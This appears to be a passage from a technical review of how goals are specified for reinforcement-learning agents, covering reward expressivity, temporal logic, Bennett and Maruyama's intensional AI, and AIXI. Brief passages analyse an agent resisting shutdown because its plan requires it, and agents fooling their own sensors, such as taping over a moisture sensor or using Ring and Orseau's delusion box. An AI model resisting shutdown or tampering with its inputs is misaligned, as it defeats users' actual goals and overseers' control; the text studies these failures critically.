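Since $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, an earlier step can weaken or cancel a preference about what follows, but cannot reverse it. The preference of the people in the flat violates this condition, because they want the robot to keep to the same side in the hall, left or right, as it did in the kitchen.

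Letting the discount differ from step to step helps with the cup task. If the designer sets both $r(t)$ and $\gamma(t)$ to 0 for every step onto a wet floor, all rewards after that step, including the one for delivery, count for nothing. The robot can then learn to stay dry until it delivers the cup without needing a memory bit. This doesn't work for the trip home, because stepping in a puddle later cannot cancel a reward the robot has already received.

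### "Never" and the price of a risk

A user who says "never enter a wet area" may reject continuity. Suppose she prefers a fast dry delivery to a slow dry one, and a slow dry one to a wet one. Continuity implies that some nonzero risk of a wet delivery would exactly cancel the advantage of speed. But if she means "never" literally, she would not accept any such risk for a faster delivery, however small.

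Raising the penalty does not remove this risk. With $\gamma = 0.9$ as before, the safe route is worth about 0.28, and a dry delivery by the four-step shortcut about 0.66. If the penalty for a wet second step is 100, the robot will still take the shortcut when the risk of getting wet is below about 0.46 per cent. A penalty of 1,000 lowers that threshold to 0.046 per cent, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

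Some tasks have several reward functions, such as one for dryness and one for speed. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on these functions only if a weighted sum of them gives the same ranking. This excludes *lexicographic* orderings, such as ranking policies by dryness and using speed only to break ties. Except in trivial cases, it also excludes ranking policies by their worst score, or maximising speed among those that reach a minimum score for dryness.

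Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, drop the continuity assumption and use rewards that are lists of numbers, compared lexicographically. They identify a simple condition under which the designer needs two numbers instead of one, and characterise the case with any number of entries. Their results assume that preferences are memoryless. They also show that optimal policies keep many of the desirable properties they have with ordinary rewards, which is not true if the designer sets a minimum score instead.

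Under a lexicographic reward, "never" is absolute, which may not be what the user wants. If every route to the study carries even a tiny risk of a puddle, a robot whose first priority is to keep dry will stay on its charger.

### Caution and keeping options open

A user might prefer a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such caution with a concave function of the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate show that a designer cannot add this caution by replacing the original Markov reward with another one. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. This is because whether a gamble is worthwhile may depend on how much the agent has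 already earned, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

The theorem covers all conceivable runs, including those that are impossible in a given flat. In some environments a suitable second reward exists, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work anywhere else. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) instead use stock augmentation, which keeps a running total as part of the state. Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that this makes it possible to state goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

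Another type of task concerns what the robot *could* do. "Always be able to return to the charger" requires the robot to avoid places from which it can't return, but not to actually go back. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. For any one flat, the designer can list the states from which the charger is out of reach and penalise entering them. If someone then installs a door that the robot can't open from the far side, the list is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has an equivalent reward in each environment, but that if the task depends on what is possible, no single reward works in all environments.

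LTL cannot express these tasks either, because an LTL formula describes only what happens in a single run. The tasks need a logic with branching futures, such as computation tree logic. Rao and Georgeff's operator "optional", which is true if something happens on at least one branch, comes from a logic of this kind.

### Comparing languages

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The policies may be random but have no memory. LTL ranks them by their probability of satisfying a formula.

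No language in the comparison was both highly expressive and easy to optimise. Reward machines, LTL and the long-run average reward can each express a task that the other two cannot. The most expressive languages can express every task that the less expressive ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimise in general.

Two small cases show that LTL and reward machines can each express something the other can't. In the first, the robot brings the blue cup, the green cup or nothing, and nothing changes afterward. A reward machine can rank these three outcomes by giving rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An LTL formula is either true or false of each run, so it must rank at least two of the outcomes equally.

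In the second case, the robot sits on its charger and sets off with probability $x$ at each step. It will eventually deliver the cup with probability 1 if $x$ is above 0, however small, but never if $x$ is 0. Under the formula $\Diamond\,\mathit{cup}$ ("eventually *cup*"), all positive values of $x$ are therefore equally good, and all are better than 0. A discounted total cannot produce this ranking because it changes continuously with $x$. If it were the same for every positive value, it would also be the same for 0.

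### Why "eventually" and "always" are hard to learn

The same sudden jump makes LTL objectives hard to learn from experience. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines what a learner can guarantee in an unknown environment. After a limited number of trial steps, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produce a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The number of steps may grow with the size of the environment and the precision required, but it may not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

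They prove that a learner can give this guarantee for a formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Deliver the cup within 500 steps and stay dry throughout" is finitary. $\Diamond\,\mathit{cup}$ and $\Box\,\neg\mathit{wet}$ ("always not *wet*") are not, because some runs leave them undecided after any number of steps.

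Their counterexample works for a robot facing a stuck door, which it can push high or low any number of times. In one flat, each high push has a small probability $p$ of opening the door, and each low push has the same probability of jamming it forever. In another flat, the effects are reversed. A push that neither opens nor jams the door has no effect. A robot that always pushes the right way eventually gets through with probability 1, and one that always pushes the wrong way never does.

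Until the door opens or jams, the robot has no evidence about which flat it is in. Whatever its method, it will then choose well at most half the time in at least one of the two flats. The chance that $N$ trial pushes all do nothing is $(1-p)^N$, so its chance of failure in that flat is at least half of this. To keep the chance below $\delta$, it needs

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

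For $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 160 pushes if $p$ is 0.01 and about 16,000 if $p$ is 0.0001. The robot doesn't know $p$, which can be arbitrarily small, so no number of pushes is enough for every flat. "Never jam the door" has the same problem, because the push that avoids jamming the door is the one that opens it.

Discounted rewards avoid the difficulty by making the mistake matter little. If getting through the door earns a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $p = 0.001$, even the right way of pushing is worth less than 0.01, because the door will probably take so long to open. A robot that chooses the wrong way therefore loses less than 0.01, even though the user never gets the cup.

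The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds in all environments, so it is compatible with the high success rates that Jackermeier and Abate reported for DeepLTL. But when Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on the formula "eventually", the number of samples needed for reliable learning rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

They describe several ways around the theorem. The designer can add a deadline, which makes the formula finitary, or supply a minimum for the transition probabilities, if she knows one. She can also let the algorithm report how close to optimal its policy is, though the report may give no useful information.

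Other researchers replace the formula with a similar objective that has an adjustable parameter, and the learned policy becomes optimal for the original formula as the parameter approaches a limit. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces this approach to work by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found cases in which the 2014 translation was wrong, and proposed one based on a different automaton. For some of these methods, a value short of the limit is good enough, but it depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the designer cannot tell whether she has reached it.

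### Goals as programs

People's own goals may not fit any of these languages. "Goals as reward-producing programs" (Davidson et al., 2025) represents goals as programs that output rewards. Abel and Ho consider this close in spirit to Sutton's hypothesis, but with more structure in how a goal is represented. They list reward programs in their comparison of goal languages as more expressive than Markov rewards and able to deal with time. A program can also count without a fixed limit, unlike a finite automaton.

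Abel and Ho suggest treating rewards as the *syntax* of a goal and the preferences they produce as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all policies alike. Still, one form can be easier to use than another. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" describe similar behaviour, but the first is better for planning because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. Markov rewards have a similar advantage because they work with *dynamic programming*, an efficient way of calculating a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

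People may not store their goals as programs, even if programs describe those goals well. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that symbolic systems are useful for describing the problems minds solve, but that neural networks increasingly explain how minds solve them. The paper cites evidence that people often depart from strict rules when they combine ideas, and that suitably trained neural networks reproduce these departures better than purely symbolic models.

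### Theorems about a given set of states

All of these theorems start from states, observations or propositions that someone has already chosen, and a different choice can change whether a task is expressible. Suppose the robot that should keep to the same side can't tell the kitchen from the hall, and acts only on what it currently senses. It then has only two deterministic policies, always left and always right. Both are acceptable, so even a reward of 0 for everything expresses the task. The people in the flat want the same thing as before, but the robot's worse sensor has made an inexpressible task trivial to express.

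Yang and colleagues likewise assume a labelling function that assigns the right propositions to every state. Subramani and colleagues use the environment's transitions as the atomic propositions, so nobody has to detect anything.

The setting that Bowling and colleagues study is closer to a robot's, because their histories contain the agent's observations. But if a wet floor and a dry one produce the same images, they produce the same history, so no preference between histories can favour the dry floor. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to preferences over what the designer experiences, which can include the true state of the floor, but the reward then has to come from someone who can see whether the floor is wet.

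## Tasks defined over perceptual states, 2021

In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama define a robot's task by what its own hardware registers, which works even when the designer cannot give the robot the true state of the floor. They need no labelling function because their basic symbols are states of the machine. They then use the definition to explain what intent is, how words get their meaning and how a machine could empathise.

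### A task as a set of machine states

The definition has four parts:

- a finite set $X = \{X_1, \ldots, X_n\}$ of binary variables, such as the bits in a machine's sensors, memory and actuators
- the set $Z$ of perceptual states. Each one assigns 0 or 1 to some or all of the variables, so there are $3^n$ of them, counting the empty one.
- the set of goal states, $G = \{z \in Z : C(z)\}$, where $C(z)$ means that $z$ satisfies some goal to an acceptable degree or with an acceptable probability
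- the set $S$ of initial states, in which the agent makes its decision. A state belongs to $S$ if it is part of at least one goal state.

The agent starts in a state $a$ from $S$. It selects a state $b$ that keeps all the values in $a$ and may add others, and writes $b$ to memory. If $b$ is in $G$, the agent has succeeded. For the cup robot, $a$ could hold the camera image and the battery charge, and $b$ could add commands for the wheels.

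This definition covers a single decision, whereas a temporal-logic formula covers a whole run. The definition doesn't constrain what happens after $b$, so a robot can succeed by writing down a good plan even if its wheels jam afterward. A designer can describe a run by including a copy of each variable for every step, but this fixes the number of steps. "Stay dry for 500 steps" can be expressed this way, but "always stay dry" has to become a rule that the robot applies at each decision.

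The definition, read literally, also lets the agent fill in its own sensor readings. If the initial state leaves a microphone bit unassigned, the agent could add "the bell is ringing" along with its response. The examples below avoid this by using only initial states that give every sensor a value.

The variables are a version of Barsalou's perceptual symbols. In *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama argue that such symbols address the grounding problem because they are physically real. If a sensor constantly writes to one memory address, the contents of that address *are* the stimulus. But a symbol that represents only itself isn't about the floor, so it can't be wrong about the floor. The user's word "wet" has to correspond to a rule over many such bits, and whether that rule picks out wet floors is as open a question as it was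 for Harnad's network.

### Why the variables are discrete

Barsalou's theory may involve continuous variables, but Bennett and Maruyama rule them out for machines because a machine's memory, sensors and actuators are all limited. Any one of these limits is enough, since a machine gains nothing from infinite detail that it cannot record, store or act on. Only finitely many differences can therefore matter to it, and binary variables are enough to represent them. For example, eight binary variables can represent a thermometer's 256 possible readings.

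I find this convincing as a claim about machines, but it doesn't make the world discrete. The amount of water on a tile varies continuously, and whoever builds the moisture sensor decides how much produces a 1.

### Light, bell and go

This example, which is not from their papers, illustrates the definition. An agent has one sensor for a light, one for a bell, and one actuator bit, *go*. Its task is to go exactly when the bell rings. Three digits represent each state, in the order light, bell, go, so 011 means the light is off, the bell is ringing and the agent goes. The goal states are 000, 011, 100 and 111.

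The extensional solution lists them all. With $l$, $b$ and $g$ for the three variables, it has four clauses of three parts each:

$$(\neg l \wedge \neg b \wedge \neg g) \vee (\neg l \wedge b \wedge g) \vee (l \wedge \neg b \wedge \neg g) \vee (l \wedge b \wedge g).$$

The intensional solution is "bell and go, or neither":

$$(b \wedge g) \vee (\neg b \wedge \neg g).$$

The list and the rule are true of the same four states. If the room had ten lights instead of one, the list would grow to 2,048 clauses of twelve parts each, while the rule would stay the same.

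Instead of either solution, a learner usually has an ostensive definition, which is a small set of correct examples that does not cover every initial state. Suppose the examples are 000 and 111. The rules "follow the bell" and "follow the light" both fit these examples, and they are equally short and equally general. A third example, 011, rules out "follow the light", because the agent went while the light was off.

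Bennett and Maruyama call an agent that only stores the examples a mimic. After these three examples, a mimic has no response when the light is on and the bell is silent. An agent that has found the bell rule correctly stays where it is. They argue that an agent looking for the weakest rule that fits the examples needs no more examples to learn than one looking for any stronger rule. In the worst case, when correct responses follow no pattern, both agents have to see every goal state.

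### Weak sentences and weak parts

The argument depends on whether "weakest" applies to the statements that form a solution or to the sentence as a whole, because the two criteria lead to different rules for the bell agent. In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, one solution is weaker than another if it is formed from weaker statements. In *Philosophical Specification*, Bennett and Maruyama look for the weakest whole sentence that implies the right examples in the situations the agent has seen.

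The three examples show the agent the correct response in three of the four situations. A rule fits the examples if it allows the correct response and forbids the opposite one in each of these three situations, so it must exclude 001, 010 and 110. The table compares four rules that fit.

| Rule | States it allows | Light on, bell silent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the examples | 000, 011, 111 | No response |
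| Follow the bell | 000, 011, 100, 111 | Stay |
| Go if there is any signal | 000, 011, 101, 111 | Go |
| Avoid the three known errors | 000, 011, 100, 101, 111 | Either |

The weakest whole sentence is the last one, because it allows the most states. It forbids only those three errors, so it allows any response in the situation the agent has not seen. If the language can express every possible rule, the weakest sentence for any set of examples allows every response in unseen situations, because forbidding one would make the sentence stronger than the examples require.

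Judging a rule by its parts avoids this problem. Each clause should have as few parts as possible without allowing a known error, and the rule should have no clauses that the examples don't need. No one-part clause avoids the known errors. Among two-part clauses that do, only "neither bell nor go" covers 000, and only "bell and go" covers 011. The second clause also covers 111, and together the two make up the bell rule. Engineers simplify logic circuits in a similar way when the output for some inputs doesn't matter, but for the learner, the output for unseen inputs does matter.

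The designer could instead restrict the language. If the agent can only state that two variables are equal, "bell equals go" is the only sentence that fits all three examples. In his 2023 work, Bennett builds statements from a limited vocabulary and counts their weakness exactly.

Neither method guarantees the right answer. If the designer had meant "go if there is any signal", 000, 111 and 011 would also have been correct examples, and an agent that prefers short clauses would have learned to follow the bell. Bennett and Maruyama require the examples to be sufficiently representative of the task, but they leave how to determine this outside the scope of their paper. Without an independent test, a designer finds out that her examples were insufficient when the agent makes a mistake.

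The same point limits their claim that the weakest rule identifies causes. They write that an agent with such a rule won't rely on mere correlations if causal relationships are observable, and that this would eliminate algorithmic bias caused by correlations. But in the first two examples, the light predicts as well as the bell, and weakness doesn't separate them. The third example does, because it shows what happens when the two signals differ. For the same reason, a robot that has seen a wet floor only in the bathroom needs to see a wet kitchen or a dry bathroom.

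### A processor and its instructions

In *Intensional Artificial Intelligence*, Bennett and Maruyama use a computer's processor as an example. They let $X$ contain every bit in the machine just before an operation and a duplicate of each bit for the moment after it. An initial state contains an instruction and its inputs, and a goal state adds the result of carrying out the instruction correctly.

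For example, the instruction ADD adds the numbers in two registers and puts the sum in a third. The extensional solution has to list every combination of registers and values, and even two 8-bit numbers can form 65,536 pairs. The intensional solution contains only the logic of binary addition and of the register labels. At each position, two input digits and the carry from the previous position determine the sum digit and the new carry, so eight cases cover numbers of any length.

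The rule is this short only if the language has variables for the carries. Suppose it has variables only for the input digits and for whether the sum overflows, and a rule must be a list of clauses like those for the bell. Then it takes 255 clauses just to express when the sum of two 8-bit numbers needs a ninth bit. Each extra digit roughly doubles that number. So the weakest parts of a rule depend on which variables the machine has.

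The intensional solution is a rule that defines a correct result, which the processor must then produce. An agent that has only the rule must search for a response that satisfies it, and Bennett and Maruyama accept that brute-force search may be intractable. They suggest adding something closer to an extensional solution to supply good guesses, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Its fixed part applied the rules of Go, and its learned part guided it towards promising moves. In their view, AlphaGo therefore had a reason for judging a move legal but relied only on correlations when judging whether it was good.

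The 2021 papers also mention a prototype that had found intensional solutions to binary addition and several string-prediction problems, and say it worked as expected. They report no data from it, so they support their claims about learning only with arguments.

### Intent as a rule

Bennett and Maruyama say that an agent that pursues the intensional solution $C$ as its goal has the intent $C$. They appeal to how people describe intentions, since someone who wants to win at chess doesn't list the games that would count as a win. In *Philosophical Specification*, they add that the intent behind a single decision is the part of the rule that the decision serves. When the bell agent goes, its intent is "bell and go".

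The definition gives the expected answer for the dental patient if her rule for a successful visit mentions the filling and not the pain. But if fillings and pain always occurred together in the examples, "filled tooth" and "pain" fit the examples equally well, like the bell and the light. An observer then has to read the rule to tell which one it mentions, which is possible only if the agent stores the rule in a readable form.

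Bennett and Maruyama's definition has more difficulty with means to an end. Ward and colleagues' coffee robot intends to resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because its plan requires this. But the weakest rule for delivering coffee doesn't include resistance, since a delivery that nobody tried to stop also succeeds. Under the definition, the robot would therefore have no intent to resist, even though that intent may be what an observer most needs to know about.

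It is also unclear how much the word "intent" adds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, argues that claims about a machine's intentionality need independent theoretical and empirical support, which words like "intent" don't provide by themselves. A program that searches for numbers satisfying the rules of addition would have the intent to add in Bennett and Maruyama's sense. An engineer can conclude from this label that the program has an explicit test for success and tries to pass it, but nothing more about the program's mind.

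### What a dinner bell means to a hungry agent

Bennett and Maruyama hold that things have meaning only in relation to a goal. Suppose an agent with a hunger drive hears a bell whenever there is food in a certain place. The bell helps the agent predict how to satisfy its hunger. The weakest rule for satisfying that hunger therefore comes to include the bell, and in this sense the bell means food to the agent.

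Bennett and Maruyama extend this to words using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of signs. In this theory, a symbol has a *sign*, such as the sound "horse", a *referent*, such as a horse, and an *interpretant*, which connects them by determining the sign's effect on whoever perceives it. Bennett and Maruyama use the intensional solution as the interpretant. An agent among people doesn't need to be told to learn their language. It will learn the words that help it reach its goals and ignore the rest.

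In *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task*, Bennett (2021) goes further and identifies the solution to a task with a system of abstract symbols. He imagines an agent with the body and drives of a dog, living among dogs whose owner rings a bell at feeding time. It comes to associate the bell, the running dogs and the sight of food with relief from hunger. After some bad experiences, it also learns that a growl means pain may follow. It may then growl at a smaller dog to get its food.

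The online essay *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* instead proposes that a variable inside an agent is a symbol for something in the world if its value lets one predict that thing well across a given set of environments. Once the bell agent has learned its rule, the light no longer affects its behavior, so by Bennett and Maruyama's account the light now means nothing to the agent. The agent's light bit is still a symbol for the lamp by the essay's test, because it accurately shows whether the lamp is on.

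If puddles never affect the cup robot's success, then under Bennett and Maruyama's design it has no reason to learn the word "wet", even if its sensors detect water perfectly. The user can give it a reason by making dryness part of its goal, but then somebody has to specify dryness before the robot has learned the word.

### The Mirror Symbol Hypothesis

*Mirror neurons* are brain cells that fire both when an individual performs an action and when it observes another performing it. Some scientists think they contribute to empathy. Bennett and Maruyama suggest that symbols in an intensional solution behave similarly, and call this the Mirror Symbol Hypothesis. The rule for a symbol is the same whether the agent acts or watches someone else act, so seeing another's experience can remind the agent of its own.

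Bennett and Maruyama use suffering as an example. An agent that sees a person suffer recalls its own suffering. If its drives made it want its own suffering to stop, it infers that the person wants theirs to stop too. This works only if the agent has drives and experiences like a person's. Otherwise it would attach the wrong purpose to what it sees. They allow that an agent without such drives could still learn from people's visible pain and pleasure, provided these affected its own goals. It could then use what it learned to make its drives more human. They accept that building human-like drives seems very difficult.

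The hypothesis makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that an agent can use its own states to read another's, and the second is that doing so makes it care. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested both with simulated agents that had to keep their own internal state within healthy limits. In support of the first claim, agents learned to infer a partner's internal state from its outward display, based on how their own states produced such displays and assuming some similarity between the two.

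The result for the second was less encouraging, because agents in three simple environments helped a partner only if the experimenters had coupled their internal states, so that one agent's distress harmed the other. Letting an agent observe its partner's state directly was not enough. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) reports the same pattern from earlier simulations. The agents had the same needs, and some had exact information about their partners' needs, but without the coupling they had no reason to help.

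*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick's 2025 master's dissertation, reports internal patterns like those of mirror neurons in small neural networks. The patterns appeared in a game about a frog and a toad when the network was neither too large nor too small and the game linked the two animals' outcomes. Wyrick finds that these patterns supported cooperation, but the evidence is modest because the game's design already promoted it. Wyrick also notes that empathy doesn't always lead to ethical action, since it can lead people to favour their own group or to relieve their own discomfort instead of helping.

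### The restatement of 2023

In *On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors*, Bennett (2023) calls his earlier explanation too vague for engineering, partly because it relied on a measure of weakness that nobody had properly defined. He describes an organism by its vocabulary, its experiences, the symbols it can derive from them, its preferences and its feelings. A situation means something to the organism if it brings up at least one symbol that the organism can attach feelings to. The organism interprets the situation using whichever of these symbols it prefers most.

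It works out another's intent in much the same way. Let $\Gamma$ be the set of goals that could explain how organism $k$ has affected organism $o$, let $n_o$ rank goals by $o$'s own preferences, and let $|Z_\alpha|$ be the weakness of goal $\alpha$, now an exact count. Then $o$ attributes to $k$ a goal

$$\gamma \in \arg\max_{\alpha \in K} |Z_\alpha|, \qquad \text{where } K = \arg\max_{\alpha \in \Gamma} n_o(\alpha).$$

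So $o$ first keeps the goals it would itself most prefer, and uses weakness only to break ties between them. This is reasonable between similar animals, but it makes $o$'s guesses about $k$ depend heavily on what $o$ wants.

Two organisms that correctly guess each other's intent may still compete. If two hungry dogs see one bone, each can correctly infer from its own hunger that the other wants it, and they may fight. Bennett describes two dogs that hunt together while competing for a mate. He argues that organisms will often try to manipulate each other at first, and that cooperation may become rational when each can perceive the other's intent and expects it to reciprocate. They may also deceive each other.

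Bennett's account of communication adapts that of the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends her audience to believe it, to recognise this intention, and to believe it because they recognise the intention. In Bennett's version, the speaker intends the listener to interpret the situation with a symbol roughly equivalent to her own. He requires the two to be able to affect each other, to have similar feelings, experiences and preferences, and to be reasonably good at pursuing their needs. An organism with very different feelings might mean what it says, yet people might not understand it or even notice it was there.

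Bennett concludes that language models mean nothing by what they say, because no feelings drive them. Yet he accepts that designers can simulate feelings with reward functions, and he knows that developers train language models to mimic human preferences. If such training gave a model something like feelings of the wrong kind, his theory would imply that it meant something people couldn't understand, rather than nothing. He needs a further argument that the training gives the model no feelings of its own.

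*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of feelings, by arguing that LLMs cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions. It accepts that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from their output. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain how a model's new sentences could inherit meaning from the human texts behind them. They also see a difficulty for this view when a model seems to refer to something new. If a text can inherit meaning, its words may mean something even though the model intends nothing by them.

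In 2021, Bennett and Maruyama illustrated mimicry with GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 gave the correct answer, 6, for $x + 4 = 10$, but for $x + 40000 = 100000$ it gave 50000 instead of 60000. The error fits their claim that GPT-3 hadn't learned the rule for arithmetic. The example doesn't show what later models have learned.

### Who supplies the goal

All of these accounts require a goal, and the definition of a task assumes one. The condition $C(z)$ means that $z$ satisfies "some arbitrary notion of a goal". *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* uses $C$ for both this condition and the rule the agent must learn. The agent can find a compact way to express the condition, but someone or something else must have already determined which states satisfy it.

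Bennett and Maruyama describe two sources from which an agent can learn a task. One is a set of correct examples chosen by people. For ethics, they assume that at any time there is a concept of what most people in a population would consider ethical, and that an agent can infer it from their words and behaviour. They warn that an agent brought up by a criminal organisation would learn the wrong lessons. The other is an objective function, such as simulated hunger or pain. The agent collects states that score well and looks for the rule behind them. Its designer must then write a function that scores the right states highly, which is a problem with any reward.

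### Fooling the sensors

Another weakness of defining a goal over sensor readings is that an agent can change the readings without changing the world. If the bell agent would rather stay where it is, it can stuff a cloth into its microphone. The bell bit is then 0, and when the agent stays with the light off, its state is 000, which is a goal state. The cup robot could similarly tape over its moisture sensor and drive through a puddle.

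A decade before Bennett and Maruyama's papers, Ring and Orseau analysed this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* using an imaginary *delusion box*. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors and replaces each observation $o$ with $d(o)$. The agent chooses the function $d$, which at first leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal depends only on its observations will learn to use the box.

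For Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, each additional step halves the value of success. Suppose the cup robot needs twelve steps to make a real delivery, but one false image of a cup on the desk would satisfy its goal at the first step. The delivery is worth $2^{-12}$. If the robot assigns probability $P$ to having a delusion box, trying to use it is worth at least $P \times 2^{-1}$. Faking the image is therefore better once $P$ exceeds $2^{-11}$, or about 0.05 per cent. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument rather than a full proof, and it concerns an idealised agent that need not be computable.

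The preference for weak rules can make this problem worse. A mimic that has only seen honest deliveries won't tape over its sensor, because it has no example of that to copy. A weak rule is useful because it also covers states outside the examples, but these can include states the agent reached by cheating.

One reply is to define the agent's goal in terms of its beliefs about the world. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes that an agent infer a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then use the model to calculate the value of a situation. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but judges to be reasonably happy because he believes they are resting in the kitchen. A delusion about them would not help him keep them well. A robot of this kind that had taped over its sensor would remember doing so and infer that the floor was probably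 still wet.

In Hibbard's approach, the designer has to describe wet floors in a way that will match something in a model the robot has not yet learned. If nothing matches, the robot fails or keeps searching. Hibbard shows with two examples that such agents can avoid self-delusion, but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors in the model become errors in the goal. In Bennett and Maruyama's framework, the model's estimate of the floor would be another set of bits in memory, and the designer would also have to prevent the agent from choosing those bits as part of its response.

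*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) gives a general way to describe such goals. For each internal state $x$ of the agent, it defines a set $\phi(x)$ of environmental states that satisfy the agent's goal. This set can contain every possible state of the environment. For example, if a goal only requires the moisture bit to be 0, every state of the floor satisfies it when the bit is 0.

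Goals about the floor itself have the opposite difficulty. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out that an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it. For example, a robot with a broken moisture sensor might keep its wheels dry all day and be unable to confirm it.

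## From perceptual symbols to physically implementable languages, 2021 to 2026

Later in 2021, Bennett dropped perceptual symbols from his definition of a task. His paper on symbol emergence kept the binary variables, initial states and goal states, but required a task's rule to be a statement in a *physically implementable language*. In such a language, the hardware fixes what each symbol does. A programming language is an example, because the arrangement of a computer's transistors determines the effect of every instruction.

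Bennett wanted to explain how words get their meaning from an agent's goals. A symbol in a programming language only connects a sign to its referent, but a word such as "wet" also needs what Peirce called an interpretant, which Bennett takes to be the rule for reaching a goal. Writing that rule in words would have made the explanation circular, so he needed something simpler than words to write it in.

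Hardware alone doesn't determine which logical operation a circuit computes, though, because somebody has to choose which voltage stands for "true". Suppose a circuit outputs a high voltage if both its inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. It computes "and" if a high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if a low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. Bennett's later definitions avoid this problem because they start from physical states, without labelling anything 0 or 1.

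### Statements that some state can make true

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, builds the language in five steps:

- He assumes a set $\Phi$ of states of the environment, and nothing about what a state contains.
- A *declarative program* is any set of states. It is true in the states it contains and false in all others. $P$ is the set of all declarative programs.
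- A *vocabulary* $\mathfrak{v}$ is a finite set of these programs. It defines an *abstraction layer*, which Bennett compares to a window onto the part of the environment where a machine's thinking takes place.
- A *statement* is a set of facts from the vocabulary that at least one state makes true together. The language is therefore $L_\mathfrak{v} = \{l \subseteq \mathfrak{v} : \bigcap l \neq \emptyset\}$.
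- A *task* is a pair $\langle I, O\rangle$. The inputs $I$ are statements, and the correct outputs $O$ are some of the statements that contain an input.

The *extension* $E_x$ of a statement $x$ is the set of all statements that contain $x$, and $E_I$ is the set of all statements that contain at least one input. A rule $\pi$ is a statement, and it is correct if $E_I \cap E_\pi = O$, which means that the correct outputs are exactly the possible outputs that contain $\pi$. In his paper on weak hypotheses, Bennett had used other names for these parts, such as "situations" and "decisions", and had called $L_\mathfrak{v}$ an *implementable language*.

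Suppose that only the cup robot's moisture bit and motor matter. Two digits can then represent its four possible states. The first is the moisture bit, and the second is 1 if the motor is running and 0 if it is not. Let the vocabulary contain three facts, *reads-wet* (the moisture bit is 1), *drive* (the motor is running) and *stop* (the motor is not running). These facts have eight subsets, but two of them contain both *drive* and *stop*, which are never true in the same state, so there are six statements.

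| Statement | States in which it is true | Size of its extension |
|---|---|---|
| The empty statement | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 6 |
| *reads-wet* | 10, 11 | 3 |
| *drive* | 01, 11 | 2 |
| *stop* | 00, 10 | 2 |
| *reads-wet*, *drive* | 11 | 1 |
| *reads-wet*, *stop* | 10 | 1 |

A statement can only join facts with "and". Without "not", this robot cannot state that its sensor reads dry. The table also shows that an extension's size depends on the vocabulary. *Reads-wet* and *stop* are each true in two states, but *reads-wet* has the larger extension because either of the other two facts can join it.

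A small task has one input, *reads-wet*, and one correct output, "*reads-wet*, *stop*". It has two correct rules, *stop* alone and "*reads-wet*, *stop*".

### Computational dualism

Bennett designed these definitions partly in response to a problem with AIXI, an imaginary agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but theorists have treated it as an upper bound on intelligence.

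The length of a program depends on the programming language. AIXI's definition uses the language of a *universal Turing machine*, an abstract computer that can run any program. For an agent that only predicts a sequence, the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee.

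Their proof works for any computable policy, such as staying on the charger. They construct a universal machine that makes AIXI give most of its weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. With all values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a small number $\varepsilon$ that the designer picks, this environment gets the weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Leaving the charger is therefore worth at most

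$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} < \varepsilon.$$

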